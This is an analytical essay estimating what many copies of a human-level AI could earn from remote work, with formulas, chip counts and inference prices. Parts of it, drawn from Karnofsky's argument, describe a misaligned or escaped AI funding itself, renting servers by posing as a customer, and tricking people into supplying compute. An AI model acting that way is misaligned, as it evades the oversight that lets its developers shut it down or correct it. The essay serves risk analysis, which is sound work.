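# How much money many copies of a human-level AI could earn from remote work

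## The claim and the calculation behind it

Remote work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer and an internet connection, such as programming, bookkeeping, translation, design or customer support. A human-level AI is one that can do nearly any of these tasks as a person could. The term refers only to ability, not to how the AI works inside or whether it resembles a person in other respects. Clients could pay such an AI for its work much as they now pay a freelancer. People who study the risks of AI care how much it could earn because an AI that earns more than it costs to run might be able to keep running without anyone's funding or permission.

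Present models meet the standard in only some kinds of work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) called their abilities "jagged" because in February leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Models have improved a good deal since then. Researchers often track this improvement by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The estimate below assumes that models fully meet the human-level standard, and it counts any shortfall as work that clients refuse to pay for.

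A developer trains a model once, at great expense. Running the trained model to do work is called inference, and it costs money for as long as it continues. A copy is one running instance of the model, working on its own task. Running a million copies takes no more training than running one, but each copy needs chips. In *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, giving more computing power to a system that can do a task likewise amounts to putting more "digital workers" on that task.

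Estimates of this kind use a few units. A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of an English word. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations done per second. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip that Nvidia makes for AI data centres.

### Why copying makes a difference

An employer who wants more human labour has to find, hire and usually train people, and the supply of people grows slowly. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, a rough calculation by a research group that follows the AI industry, starts from the fact that the number of AI chips can double in a year, while the human population cannot. If AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce could grow as fast as the supply of chips.

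Copying an AI also preserves its skills. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a company that copies its best engineer a million times, including the engineer's judgement and tacit knowledge, so the price of filling a post falls to the price of the computing power it uses. Patel is only 25% sure that firms will work roughly this way, but a copy of trained software does not need to be trained again. *AI and the Economy* (2026) adds that AI labour can work without fatigue and in many places at once.

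*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes artificial labour as like labour in production, because it does tasks that would otherwise need a worker, and like capital in accumulation, because its owner can buy more of it out of past income. A human engineer cannot spend their earnings on duplicating themselves, but an AI, or whoever runs it, can more or less do so, provided there are chips to rent.

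If one copy of a model cannot do a certain kind of job, a million copies probably cannot either, whereas a million people would include some who could. The copies would also compete with one another for work, because they would offer clients the same skills.

### Karnofsky's argument

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether AIs no more intelligent than people could still defeat humanity through their numbers and resources. He set aside the assumption behind the older case for fearing AI, which owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and involves systems far more intelligent than people, able to invent decisive weapons or persuade anyone of anything.

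1. Someone trains an AI that can do roughly the same intellectual tasks as a person. It has no body, but it can do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do.
2. Training such an AI takes vastly more computing power than running it. Whoever trained it could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a number equal to some 5–10% of the world's working-age population.
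3. The copies can do work of economic value. The money from that work buys or rents more hardware, which runs more copies, and the population could soon reach billions.
4. The copies can also do research on using computing power more efficiently, so that the same hardware runs more of them.
5. Each copy might have the skills of an unusually well-paid person. Together they could have an economy of their own at least as big as the human one, and if they coordinated against people, that would be a threat to civilisation even though no single copy was a genius.

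Karnofsky supposes for the sake of argument that the AIs are hostile. The usual word is misaligned, which means that an AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The earning step does not depend on whether AIs will turn out that way, since clients would pay a well-behaved AI the same fees.

The number of copies is better supported than the claim that they could earn money. Karnofsky calculates the number explicitly, and people in the industry have made similar claims. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each able to work independently on unrelated tasks. That is around a hundredth of Karnofsky's figure, but still a very large workforce. Karnofsky doesn't calculate what the copies could earn. He writes that they "can probably be used to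 make more money", then moves on to what they could do with it.

How much this gap matters depends on who is running the copies. Karnofsky expects by default that companies will run enormous numbers of AIs because it is profitable. In that world the companies collect the income, and a misaligned AI has to divert some of it or get resources another way. But Karnofsky also considers a world in which people create few AIs, and thinks it is in many ways more dangerous, because a single AI could then copy itself with little competition for server space. It might persuade or trick people into renting the servers for it. Unless the AI stole its computing power, it could run only as many copies as it could pay for, and its earnings would determine how fast everything else could proceed.

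Besides paid remote work, Karnofsky's essay has the copies trading in financial markets and developing valuable inventions, though he admits it is hard to say how fast either would bring in money. Income from remote work is easier to estimate because there are wages, freelance markets and chip rental prices to base it on. The estimate that follows leaves out trading and invention, so it would be too low for an AI that turned out to be good at them.

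### The formula

The central quantity is the net margin, which is what a copy collects per running hour minus what that hour costs to run:

**Net margin per running hour = p × v × u × a × (1 − f) − c**

where

- p is the pay for one human-hour of work, meaning the amount of work a competent person would get through in an hour;
- v is the number of human-hours of work that the copy does in one hour of running;
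- u is the share of running time that the copy spends on billable work, as opposed to looking for clients, bidding for jobs or answering questions about them;
- a is the acceptance rate, the share of delivered work that a client judges good enough to pay for;
- f is the share of the payment that goes in fees and losses, such as a freelance platform's commission, payment charges and money stuck in frozen accounts;
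- c is the running cost, the price of an hour of inference.

Some of these, such as speed, behave differently for an AI than for a person. Amodei expects a powerful model to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the software and physical world it interacts with may slow it down. That would make v much larger than 1. But if the extra speed came from using more chips, c would rise along with v, and the copy would not be 10 or 100 times as profitable.

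A freelancer has living expenses even between jobs, but a copy with no work can be shut down, and an operator who rents by the hour then stops paying for the hardware. So u covers only the hours in which the copy is running and nobody is paying for its work. An operator who rents the chips by the month would also need to count the idle hours. Rejected work earns nothing but takes as much computing to produce as accepted work.

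A useful way to rearrange the formula is through the cost ratio, which is what the AI's inference costs on a task divided by what a person would be paid to do it. In the symbols above this is c ÷ (p × v). The net margin is positive exactly when

**u × a × (1 − f) > c ÷ (p × v)**

An AI can cost less than a person and still lose money. If inference costs 5% of a human wage, a copy makes money only if it earns more than 5% of that wage after fees, averaged over all its running time, including unpaid hours and rejected work. The margin is wide with the first set of inputs below and fairly narrow with the second.

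### A generous case and a cautious case

Both cases are illustrations, not forecasts. They were chosen to be far apart, and both use a placeholder running cost of $2 an hour. The generous case takes its pay and round-the-clock hours from the researcher Carl Shulman, who estimated in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* that an AI working all 8,760 hours of the year would earn close to a million dollars in wages. It also assumes that every hour is billable, clients accept all the work and nobody takes a cut.

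| | Generous case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per human-hour (p) | $100 | $30 |
| Human-hours done per running hour (v) | 1 | 1 |
| Share of time on billable work (u) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Acceptance rate (a) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fees and losses (f) | 0 | 0.3 |
| Collected per running hour | $100 | $2.63 |
| Running cost (c) | $2 | $2 |
| **Net margin per running hour** | **$98** | **about $0.63** |
| **Net margin per year of continuous running** | **about $858,000** | **about $5,500** |

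No input in the cautious case is far-fetched on its own. Plenty of people do remote work for $30 an hour, and a newcomer with no reputation might well spend most of its time looking for jobs. But a quarter of the time, half of the work and 70% of the money multiply to 8.75%, so the copy collects less than nine cents for each dollar it would earn if it were paid for every hour it ran. Hourly pay differs between the two cases by a factor of a little over 3, but the amount collected differs by a factor of 38. The net margin differs by a factor of more than 150, because the running cost takes up most of what the copy collects in the cautious case.

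Which inputs are worth debating depends on the case. In the generous case, the acceptance rate could fall to 2% before the copy stopped covering its costs, and doubling the running cost from $2 to $4 would hardly matter. In the cautious case, an acceptance rate of 38% leaves no margin, while 75% roughly triples it.

The cautious case is just as sensitive to the running cost, and it makes a loss once c passes about $2.63 an hour, which is close to real prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions in mid-October stood at $2.74 for an hour of one H100, while the median advertised price was $3.53. If a copy needed a whole H100 to itself, the cautious case would lose about 11 cents an hour at the lower price and about 90 cents at the higher. The generous case would still make more than $96 an hour in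 profit at either price. It is therefore especially important to find out whether a copy needs a small fraction of a chip, a whole chip or several at once, at least for anyone who thinks the cautious inputs are nearer the truth.

The formula holds pay fixed no matter how many copies are looking for work, which matters little for one copy but a great deal for a million. It also leaves out the delay between doing a job and getting paid, and who ends up controlling the money a copy collects.

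### Three thresholds

Discussions of AIs that earn money tend to conflate covering their own costs, growing from their earnings, and matching the budget of a large company or a state. These require very different amounts of money, and evidence that an AI could cover its own costs is weak evidence that it could match such a budget.

An AI is self-funding if it earns enough to cover its own computing costs without money from a developer or backer. Even a single copy can qualify. In the cautious case, a copy earns 63 cents an hour more than its computing costs, or $5,500 a year. This matters to someone worried about misaligned AI because cutting off the developer's money would no longer be enough to stop the copy, though a surplus that small does not make it powerful.

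To grow from its earnings, an AI needs a surplus to spend on running more copies. The return per cycle is the number of dollars collected, once the client has paid, for each dollar spent on computing. It is 50 in the generous case and about 1.3 in the cautious one. Any return above 1 allows some growth, at a speed that depends on how long each cycle takes. But the new copies must also find clients on terms that are not much worse, or the return falls towards 1 and growth stops.

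Edhan and Hellman study the same condition for a whole economy. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which the savings generated by machines and artificial labour can finance further automation without the savings of human workers. They also ask whether the condition still holds as automation advances and requires more investment, which is the economy-wide version of asking whether the thousandth copy earns as much as the first. They separate this financial question from the technical one of whether machines can produce more machines. The distinction also applies to a single AI, which might be able to copy itself flawlessly and still run out of money.

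One way to judge whether the copies could match a large organisation is to compare their total earnings with OpenAI's spending on computing, which Epoch AI puts at $13 billion a year in mid-2025, up from $6 billion a year earlier. In the generous case, about 15,000 copies would earn that much in a year after spending about $265 million on their own computing. In the cautious case, it would take about 2.4 million copies, and they would have to spend nearly $42 billion on computing to have $13 billion left. They would also have to deliver over 5 billion human-hours of work, half of which clients would reject. At 2,000 hours a year, that is the working time of 2.6 million people, more than the 2.1 million employed by the world's largest employer.

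If 300 million copies, in line with Karnofsky's "several hundred million", each cleared the generous case's $858,000, they would make about $258 trillion a year, roughly twice the present output of the world economy. Clients could not pay that much, so with that many copies working, pay, hours sold or both would have to be far lower than the generous case assumes. With the cautious inputs, the total is about $1.6 trillion a year, which is not obviously impossible but is still more than most governments spend.

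## How many copies the available chips could run

Whether 300 million copies could ever run at once depends on how many chips there are and how much of a chip each copy needs. Researchers can estimate the number of chips to within about a factor of two, but their estimates of what each copy needs differ by a factor of tens of thousands, partly because nobody has yet run an AI that meets the human-level standard in every kind of remote work.

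### Dividing training by running

Karnofsky's figure comes from a footnote in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training costs so much more than running because it puts the model through an enormous body of examples, while a working copy processes only the task in front of it. Karnofsky assumed 10^30 FLOP to train the first human-level AI and 10^14 FLOP/s to run one copy:

**10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time**

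The chips used to train the AI could run about 300 million copies at once if training took a year, or about 1.2 billion if it took three months.

Both inputs come from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimated how much computing such an AI might need, partly by comparison with the human brain. Karnofsky's figure for the computing needed to run one copy is about a tenth of the report's central estimate of 10^15. Using the central estimate instead, with nothing else changed, would cut the count to 30 million. Karnofsky notes that adopting all the report's central assumptions would raise the count, because his own inputs fit an AI that arrives fairly early, around 2036.

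Spread over a year, 10^30 FLOP is about 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so a training run of this size would take over 30 million H100s running at peak speed all year. Real training runs achieve much less than peak speed. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, assumes 40% of peak, which would raise the requirement to about 80 million H100s.

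The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a two-thousandth of the 10^30 FLOP that Karnofsky assumed. Grok 4's training computation could run only about 160,000 copies for a year at 10^14 FLOP/s each. Training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace one would reach 10^30 FLOP nearly five years after Grok 4. If a much smaller run produces a human-level AI before then, running hundreds of millions of copies will take more chips than the developer used to train it.

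### The world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, the latest date with measured totals, at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Between 12 and 16 million of these were probably running, depending on whether chips take two quarters or one to enter service after they are sold.

Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held through 2026, the total sold would be a little over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year, with between 33 and 42 million running. In April 2025, Dean forecast that 40 million would be available by then and 100 million by the end of 2027, so the build-out seems to be slightly ahead of that forecast.

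All the AI chips now running in the world, used at their full rated speed for a year, could therefore together just about carry out Karnofsky's training run. The same chips could also run about 400 million copies at 10^14 FLOP/s each, even if no one had done a training run that large. For estimating income, the 10^14 FLOP/s needed to run each copy matters much more than the 10^30 FLOP needed for training.

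An H100-equivalent is a rough unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* defines it by the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do, so one Google TPUv7 chip counts as about 2.3 H100s. Most of its estimates have error ranges that span a factor of about two. The unit also ignores memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, which often limits inference more than arithmetic does. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew much faster than its raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold over the same period. A count in H100-equivalents may therefore understate how quickly the number of copies that could run is growing.

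### Counting by tokens

Epoch AI used a different method for OpenAI in October 2025. It estimated how many tokens the company's chips were producing each day and how many tokens are equivalent to one day of human work.

It estimated the number of tokens a day in two ways. One was to divide the computation available by the computation needed per token. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference, some 44% of its total at the time. Inference uses only 5% to 30% of a chip's peak computing speed, so these chips could do about 10^25 FLOP a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably used 50 to 300 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to produce each token. Each parameter takes two operations, so a token would need 100 to 600 billion FLOP, and the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

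The other method starts from usage. ChatGPT was sending perhaps 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Customers who reach the model through their own software add about 4 trillion more, for a total of 20 trillion a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods and got a median of about 19 trillion a day. The size of that estimate is plausible, since Google's models were reportedly processing 980 trillion tokens a month in July 2025, or a little over 30 trillion a day.

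A day of human work is harder to convert into tokens. People think at around 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but only if a GPT-5 token gets as much done as a token of human thought.

Epoch AI also made an estimate based on the tokens used to finish whole tasks. METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete, has measured GPT-5 on software tasks with known human working times. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day. At that rate, the same 19 trillion tokens could do the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining both approaches, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

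The task-based figure seems the better guide to earnings because clients pay for finished work, but it is biased because all the tasks are in software. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would amount to, and if it cannot do a job at all, using more tokens does not help.

Epoch AI's 7 million workers each work eight hours a day, so for a comparison with Karnofsky's copies, they count as only about 2.3 million copies running round the clock. The 480,000 H100-equivalents were also all the chips OpenAI had for inference, so the company could have deployed these workers only by cutting off everyone using ChatGPT.

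### Counting by brains

Before good data on tokens existed, people usually estimated the number of digital workers by dividing the available computing power by that of a human brain. Epoch AI does this for comparison. OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day is about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, which is enough for roughly 100,000 workers at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain.

The post describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, which does not match its figures. Seven million is 70 times 100,000, or 60 times the unrounded 116,000. A simulated brain running all day would also do three eight-hour shifts, so on equal hours the gap is a factor of about 20.

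Nobody knows how much computing a brain does, and there is no strong reason why an AI should need the same amount. Based on Epoch AI's other inputs, GPT-5 has to produce between 28 and 280 tokens a second to keep up with a person on METR's software tasks, which takes roughly 3 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Karnofsky's 10^14, chosen in 2022 without any such data, is near the top of that range, while the brain figure is at least six times the top. The brain method therefore probably gives too few copies for work that models can already do, though its estimate could be about right or too high for work they cannot yet do.

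### Copies and their speed

Some estimates give the number of copies and others give the amount of human work they could do, and the two can differ greatly. Amodei expects millions of instances, far fewer than in Karnofsky's estimate. But if each worked at 10 to 100 times human speed, a few million would do as much work as tens or hundreds of millions of people, which would account for most of the difference.

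Operators can trade one for the other. Dean explains that a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to produce the next token, and that one reading can serve many copies. Running more copies on a chip makes better use of each reading, but each copy also needs its own memory for a record of the text it has processed so far, so operators can add copies only until the memory is full.

Dean's example uses 1,000 of the specialised chips that a leading company might have in 2027, running a model with 10 trillion parameters. Together, the chips can do as much arithmetic as 100,000 H100s. When its memory is full, each chip serves 440 copies, for a total of 440,000 copies that each produce 45 tokens a second. If each group of ten chips serves only ten copies, each copy produces 1,350 tokens a second, but the total falls to 1,000 copies.

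The slow arrangement produces about 20 million tokens a second in total, and the fast one produces 1.35 million. Making each copy 30 times faster therefore cuts total output by more than nine-tenths. An AI that sold its work by the job would earn more from the slow arrangement unless clients paid a very large premium for speed. Even in the slow arrangement, each copy produces 45 tokens a second, which is about five times the speed of human thought on Epoch AI's figure.

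The estimate of 440 copies per chip also depends on how much text each copy has to hold in memory. Dean assumes an average of 20,000 tokens. A copy partway through a long project might need ten times as many, in which case only about 44 copies would fit on a chip.

AI 2027 takes a middle course. Dean projects that in early 2027 the leading company will run 300,000 copies as AI researchers at 230 tokens a second, and by the end of that year 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. The forecast's summary gives a higher figure of about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, which would produce about 2.6 times as many tokens as the detailed projection. Either way, the copies use only 6% of the company's computing power, because Dean expects most of the rest to go to experiments, training and generating data. If the company used all its computing power to run copies, it could run about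 10 million at the same speed.

### Why the first human-level copies might be few

Models now do better on hard problems if they generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If an AI could match people only by reasoning at great length, or by trying each task many times and keeping the best attempt, each copy would need much more computing power. The same chips would then run far fewer copies.

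Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes this argument in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, with a rough calculation for AIs as capable as top human experts. OpenAI was then spending about $5 billion a year on computing. If that tripled each year for three years, it would reach about $15 million an hour. Greenblatt supposes that a top expert costs $300 an hour and that an AI of equal ability at first costs ten times as much, or $3,000 an hour. The budget would pay for 5,000 copies running at a time. Because each copy works about four times as many hours as a person, together they would do the work of about 20,000 experts.

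The spending part of this has held up well so far. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, slightly more than the $45 billion that two triplings would give. The tenfold cost is only a supposition, but if it is right, copies could not pay for themselves. An AI as capable as the best people in the world, but with a cost ratio of 10, would earn back just a tenth of its computing bill even if clients accepted all its work, and its developer would have to cover the rest.

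Greenblatt expects this stage to be short. GPT-4o mini came roughly a year and a half after GPT-4 and was about 100 times cheaper, with perhaps the same overall capability. That implies efficiency rose about 20-fold a year, a rate at which a cost ratio of 10 would fall to 1 in about nine months. Greenblatt admits to picking a striking example, but thinks AI's own contribution to research will probably more than make up for this. If efficiency instead rose 50-fold a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million within a year. In a reply to a commenter, Greenblatt said the period of scarcity could plausibly last three months or less.

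The historical range is wider than that. Epoch AI finds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. An initial 20,000 copies would grow to a million in about seven months at the fastest rate and about 21 months at the slowest. These trends may not hold for a model that has only just reached human level.

Greenblatt points out that spending less computing on each task and doing more tasks may be better, even when expert-level work is possible. An AI that needed money could start by selling ordinary work that it does cheaply and leave the hardest jobs until later.

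### What a developer could run and what an outsider could rent

To make the estimates easier to compare, the table divides each one by the number of chips it assumes, which gives the number of copies that one H100-equivalent could run around the clock at human speed. The last column multiplies this by 40 million H100-equivalents, towards the upper end of the late-2026 range, and assumes that the world's AI chips do nothing else.

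| Basis of the estimate | Copies per H100-equivalent | Copies on 40 million |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, human thinking speed | about 55 | 2.2 billion |
| Dean, early 2027 | about 20 | 800 million |
| *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, chips at full use | 10 | 400 million |
| Epoch AI, tokens used on METR's tasks | 1.7 to 17 | 70 to 670 million |
| Epoch AI, median | about 5 | 200 million |
| Epoch AI, brain-equivalents | about 0.24 | 10 million |
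| Greenblatt, at $2.74 per H100-hour | about 0.001 | 40,000 |

A few copies per chip seems a reasonable guess for work that models already do well, but one copy might need hundreds of chips for the hardest work an AI can do.

The newest count supports roughly one copy per chip for the best models. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which limits chip production, to project how many chips the industry can make from 2025 to 2027. They then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip can serve. Running top models nonstop, these chips would supply as many working hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Since a full-time employee works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, that is roughly 33 to 167 million copies running at once. If the chips come to about 100 million H100-equivalents, in line with Dean's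 forecast, each H100-equivalent would run between a third of a copy and 1.7 copies.

Li and Bye count hours of work, but an agent may do much more or much less in an hour than a person would. Their central estimate is that the same hardware could run 1.9 billion copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model. If a cheaper model is good enough, an operator could run at least ten times as many copies.

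No single developer has more than a fraction of these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these median estimates for the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.6 million |

OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between inference and research in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic would each roughly quadruple their capacity during the year, to about 7 million and 5 million H100-equivalents respectively. If OpenAI still uses half of its chips for inference, that half could run about 17 million copies at five per chip. They would do the work of about 50 million people on eight-hour days,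 compared with 7 million in autumn 2025. This assumes that OpenAI's current models need no more computing per task than GPT-5 did, and that the company would again turn away its paying users.

An outsider, whether a small firm or an AI that has escaped its developer, can use only the chips it manages to rent or hijack. Renting is normal in this industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Customers usually don't have to appear in person to rent a server, so Karnofsky thinks an AI could rent one without human help by posing as a customer. The outsider would also need the model's weights (its trained parameters), which the leading American companies mostly keep to themselves.

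Finding a large number of chips would be harder than finding a few. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and they have their own needs and big customers to supply. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Rental prices rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, and *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of inference.

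How much this would hold an outsider back depends on what its copies earn. If its margins were like those in the generous case, it could outbid nearly anyone for chips and quickly increase its share of the world's stock. With the cautious inputs, it would be one more customer in a tight market. Renting a thousand H100s costs about $24 million a year at the mid-October transaction price of $2.74 an hour each. They would run around 5,000 copies on Epoch AI's median estimate, 240 on the brain estimate, and slightly less than one at the costs Greenblatt assumes for the first expert-level AIs.

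## What an hour of AI work costs to run

The generous and cautious cases both use a placeholder of $2 an hour for the running cost, c. An operator can pay for inference either by buying tokens from a company that runs the model or by renting chips and running the model itself. Each gives its own way of working out c:

**c = v × tokens per human-hour of work × price per token**

**c = chips per copy × rental price per chip-hour**

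Both cases set v to 1, so an hour of running and a human-hour of work cost the same.

### Buying tokens

Epoch AI did the first calculation for GPT-5 in 2025. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on an hour-long METR task, which cost $1 to $10 at OpenAI's price of $10 per million output tokens. An engineer might earn $50 to $100 for the same hour, so GPT-5 cost between 1% and 20% as much as the engineer.

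The best models now cost more per token. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each cost $40 per million output tokens (OpenAI, *Flagship models*; Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). If they needed as many tokens as GPT-5 did, an hour-long task would cost between $4 and $40.

A model with a higher price per token may still cost less per task if it needs fewer tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model cost less per task than its predecessors despite its higher token price, and that in several evaluations it got better results with far fewer output tokens. Cheaper tokens can also bring only small savings. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT 5.6 Sol and Fable 5* reports that tokens for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, cost 50% to 60% as much as those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but that the average benchmark task cost $0.94 with K3 and $1.04 with Sol. K3 must therefore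 have used roughly one and a half to two times as many tokens. A low token price is weak evidence that a model is cheap to use for work.

Epoch AI's calculation also treats every token as output, but an agent reads far more than it writes. An agent works in steps, such as running a command, looking at the result and deciding what to do next. At each step the model needs the record of the job so far, which the seller bills as input. Sellers cache (store) text the model has already processed and charge much less when it comes up again. Cached input costs a twentieth of the normal input price for GPT-6.2 Astra and a fortieth for Claude Fable 5.2. According to Notes by Lex's *Kimi K3*, Moonshot says that over 90% of the input in coding work on its service comes from the cache.

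As an illustration, suppose that one human-hour of work takes 100 steps, and that at each step the model reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Over the whole task it reads 5 million tokens, 90% of them cached, and writes 100,000. With GPT-6.2 Astra the bill is:

- 4.5 million cached input tokens at $0.40 per million, or $1.80
- 0.5 million new input tokens at $8 per million, or $4.00
- 0.1 million output tokens at $40 per million, or $4.00

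The total is $9.80, or $44 without caching. The table shows the same calculation for three other models. GPT-6.2 Sol is OpenAI's cheaper current model, and Kimi K3 is one of the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

| Model | New input, cached input and output, per million tokens | Cost of one human-hour | Cost ratio at $30 an hour | Cost ratio at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
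| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8, $0.40, $40 | $9.80 | 33% | 10% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8, $0.20, $40 | $8.90 | 30% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | $3, $0.30, $15 | $4.35 | 15% | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2, $0.10, $10 | $2.45 | 8% | 2% |

The table assumes that all four models use the same number of tokens, which they won't in practice. The number of steps and the amount of text the model reads at each step are also guesses, and halving either would cut the cost considerably.

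Smaller charges add to the cost of running a copy. OpenAI charges 25% more than its normal input price for text that it stores for reuse, which would add at most $1 to the Astra bill. The copy also needs somewhere to run programs, and a virtual machine with 4 GB of memory costs $0.36 an hour. Each web search costs a cent, plus the price of the tokens needed to read the results. These charges are small next to a $100 wage, but they matter when a copy collects only $2.63 an hour, as in the cautious case.

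The price also depends on how soon the operator needs an answer. OpenAI takes 40% off eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours. Its fastest service costs three times the standard price, rising to six times in March 2027. Anthropic sells a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token. A copy in that mode could cost five times as much per running hour while doing 2.5 times as much work, so its cost ratio would double.

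### Renting chips

An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At Epoch AI's median of about five copies per chip, each copy would cost $0.59 an hour. Epoch AI's range based on METR's tasks, 1.7 to 17 copies per chip, puts the cost between $0.17 and $1.74. A copy that needed a whole chip would cost $2.95. The bottom of Li and Bye's range for top models is a third of a copy per chip, or three chips per copy, which would cost nearly $9.

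So for the best models, renting chips might cost about as much as buying tokens, or several times less. Newer chips do more work in an hour but cost much more to rent. The table compares EconoTimes' figures with the October list prices of Nebius, a cloud company, reported in TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. The last column gives a very large cloud company's cost of owning and running the chip. It comes from *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar*, part of a set of benchmarks by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm.

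| Chip | Implied rental price, 28 November | Nebius list price from 1 October | Owner's cost, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | $4.50 | $1.17 |
| H200 | $6.88 | $5.40 | $1.22 |
| B200 | $9.52 | $8.50 | $1.73 |
| B300 | $10.85 | $9.50 | $2.26 |

Measured speeds can replace a guess about how many copies run on each chip. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* covers DeepSeek V4 Pro doing realistic agent work on B300 chips, with each user getting about 50 tokens a second. The cost was $0.011 per million tokens, counting both tokens read and tokens written. A B300 costs its owner $2.26 an hour, so each one must have processed about 205 million tokens an hour. The human-hour in the example above takes 5.1 million tokens, or about 2.5% of a chip-hour. That costs 27 cents at the November rental price, or about 6 cents for a company that owns its chips.

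These very low figures are for a cheap model. In The Decoder's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per benchmark task, less than a twentieth of Kimi K3's cost, so anyone willing to use a weaker model could already get low prices.

Running a stronger model takes many chips. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, and cites Moonshot's recommendation to run it on 64 or more chips. Renting 64 B300s would cost about $694 an hour at the November price, or $6.1 million a year, which is more than a single copy could earn. If 160 copies shared the chips and each did one human-hour of work per hour, renting would cost the same as buying K3's tokens in the example above. With 500 copies, it would cost about $1.40 an hour per copy.

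A small group of copies would therefore do better to buy tokens or run a smaller model. To save money by hosting itself on the strongest open weights, an AI would need a lot of capital and enough clients for a hundred or more copies.

### Why a seller's price differs from the running cost

Part of the difference comes from sharing chips among many customers, as in Dean's example of copies per chip. SemiAnalysis put the owner's cost of running DeepSeek V4 Pro on one Nvidia system at $0.008 per million tokens with about 993 simultaneous users, and $0.177 with two. A large seller can stay near the lower cost by combining work from thousands of customers, while an operator with only two copies pays close to the higher one.

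Those two users do get faster answers, but each token costs more. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, the same model cost between $1.41 and $5.92 per million tokens, depending on the chip, when each user received 200 tokens a second. The system in the previous paragraph cost $2.10 per million tokens at that speed, more than 200 times what it cost with 993 users.

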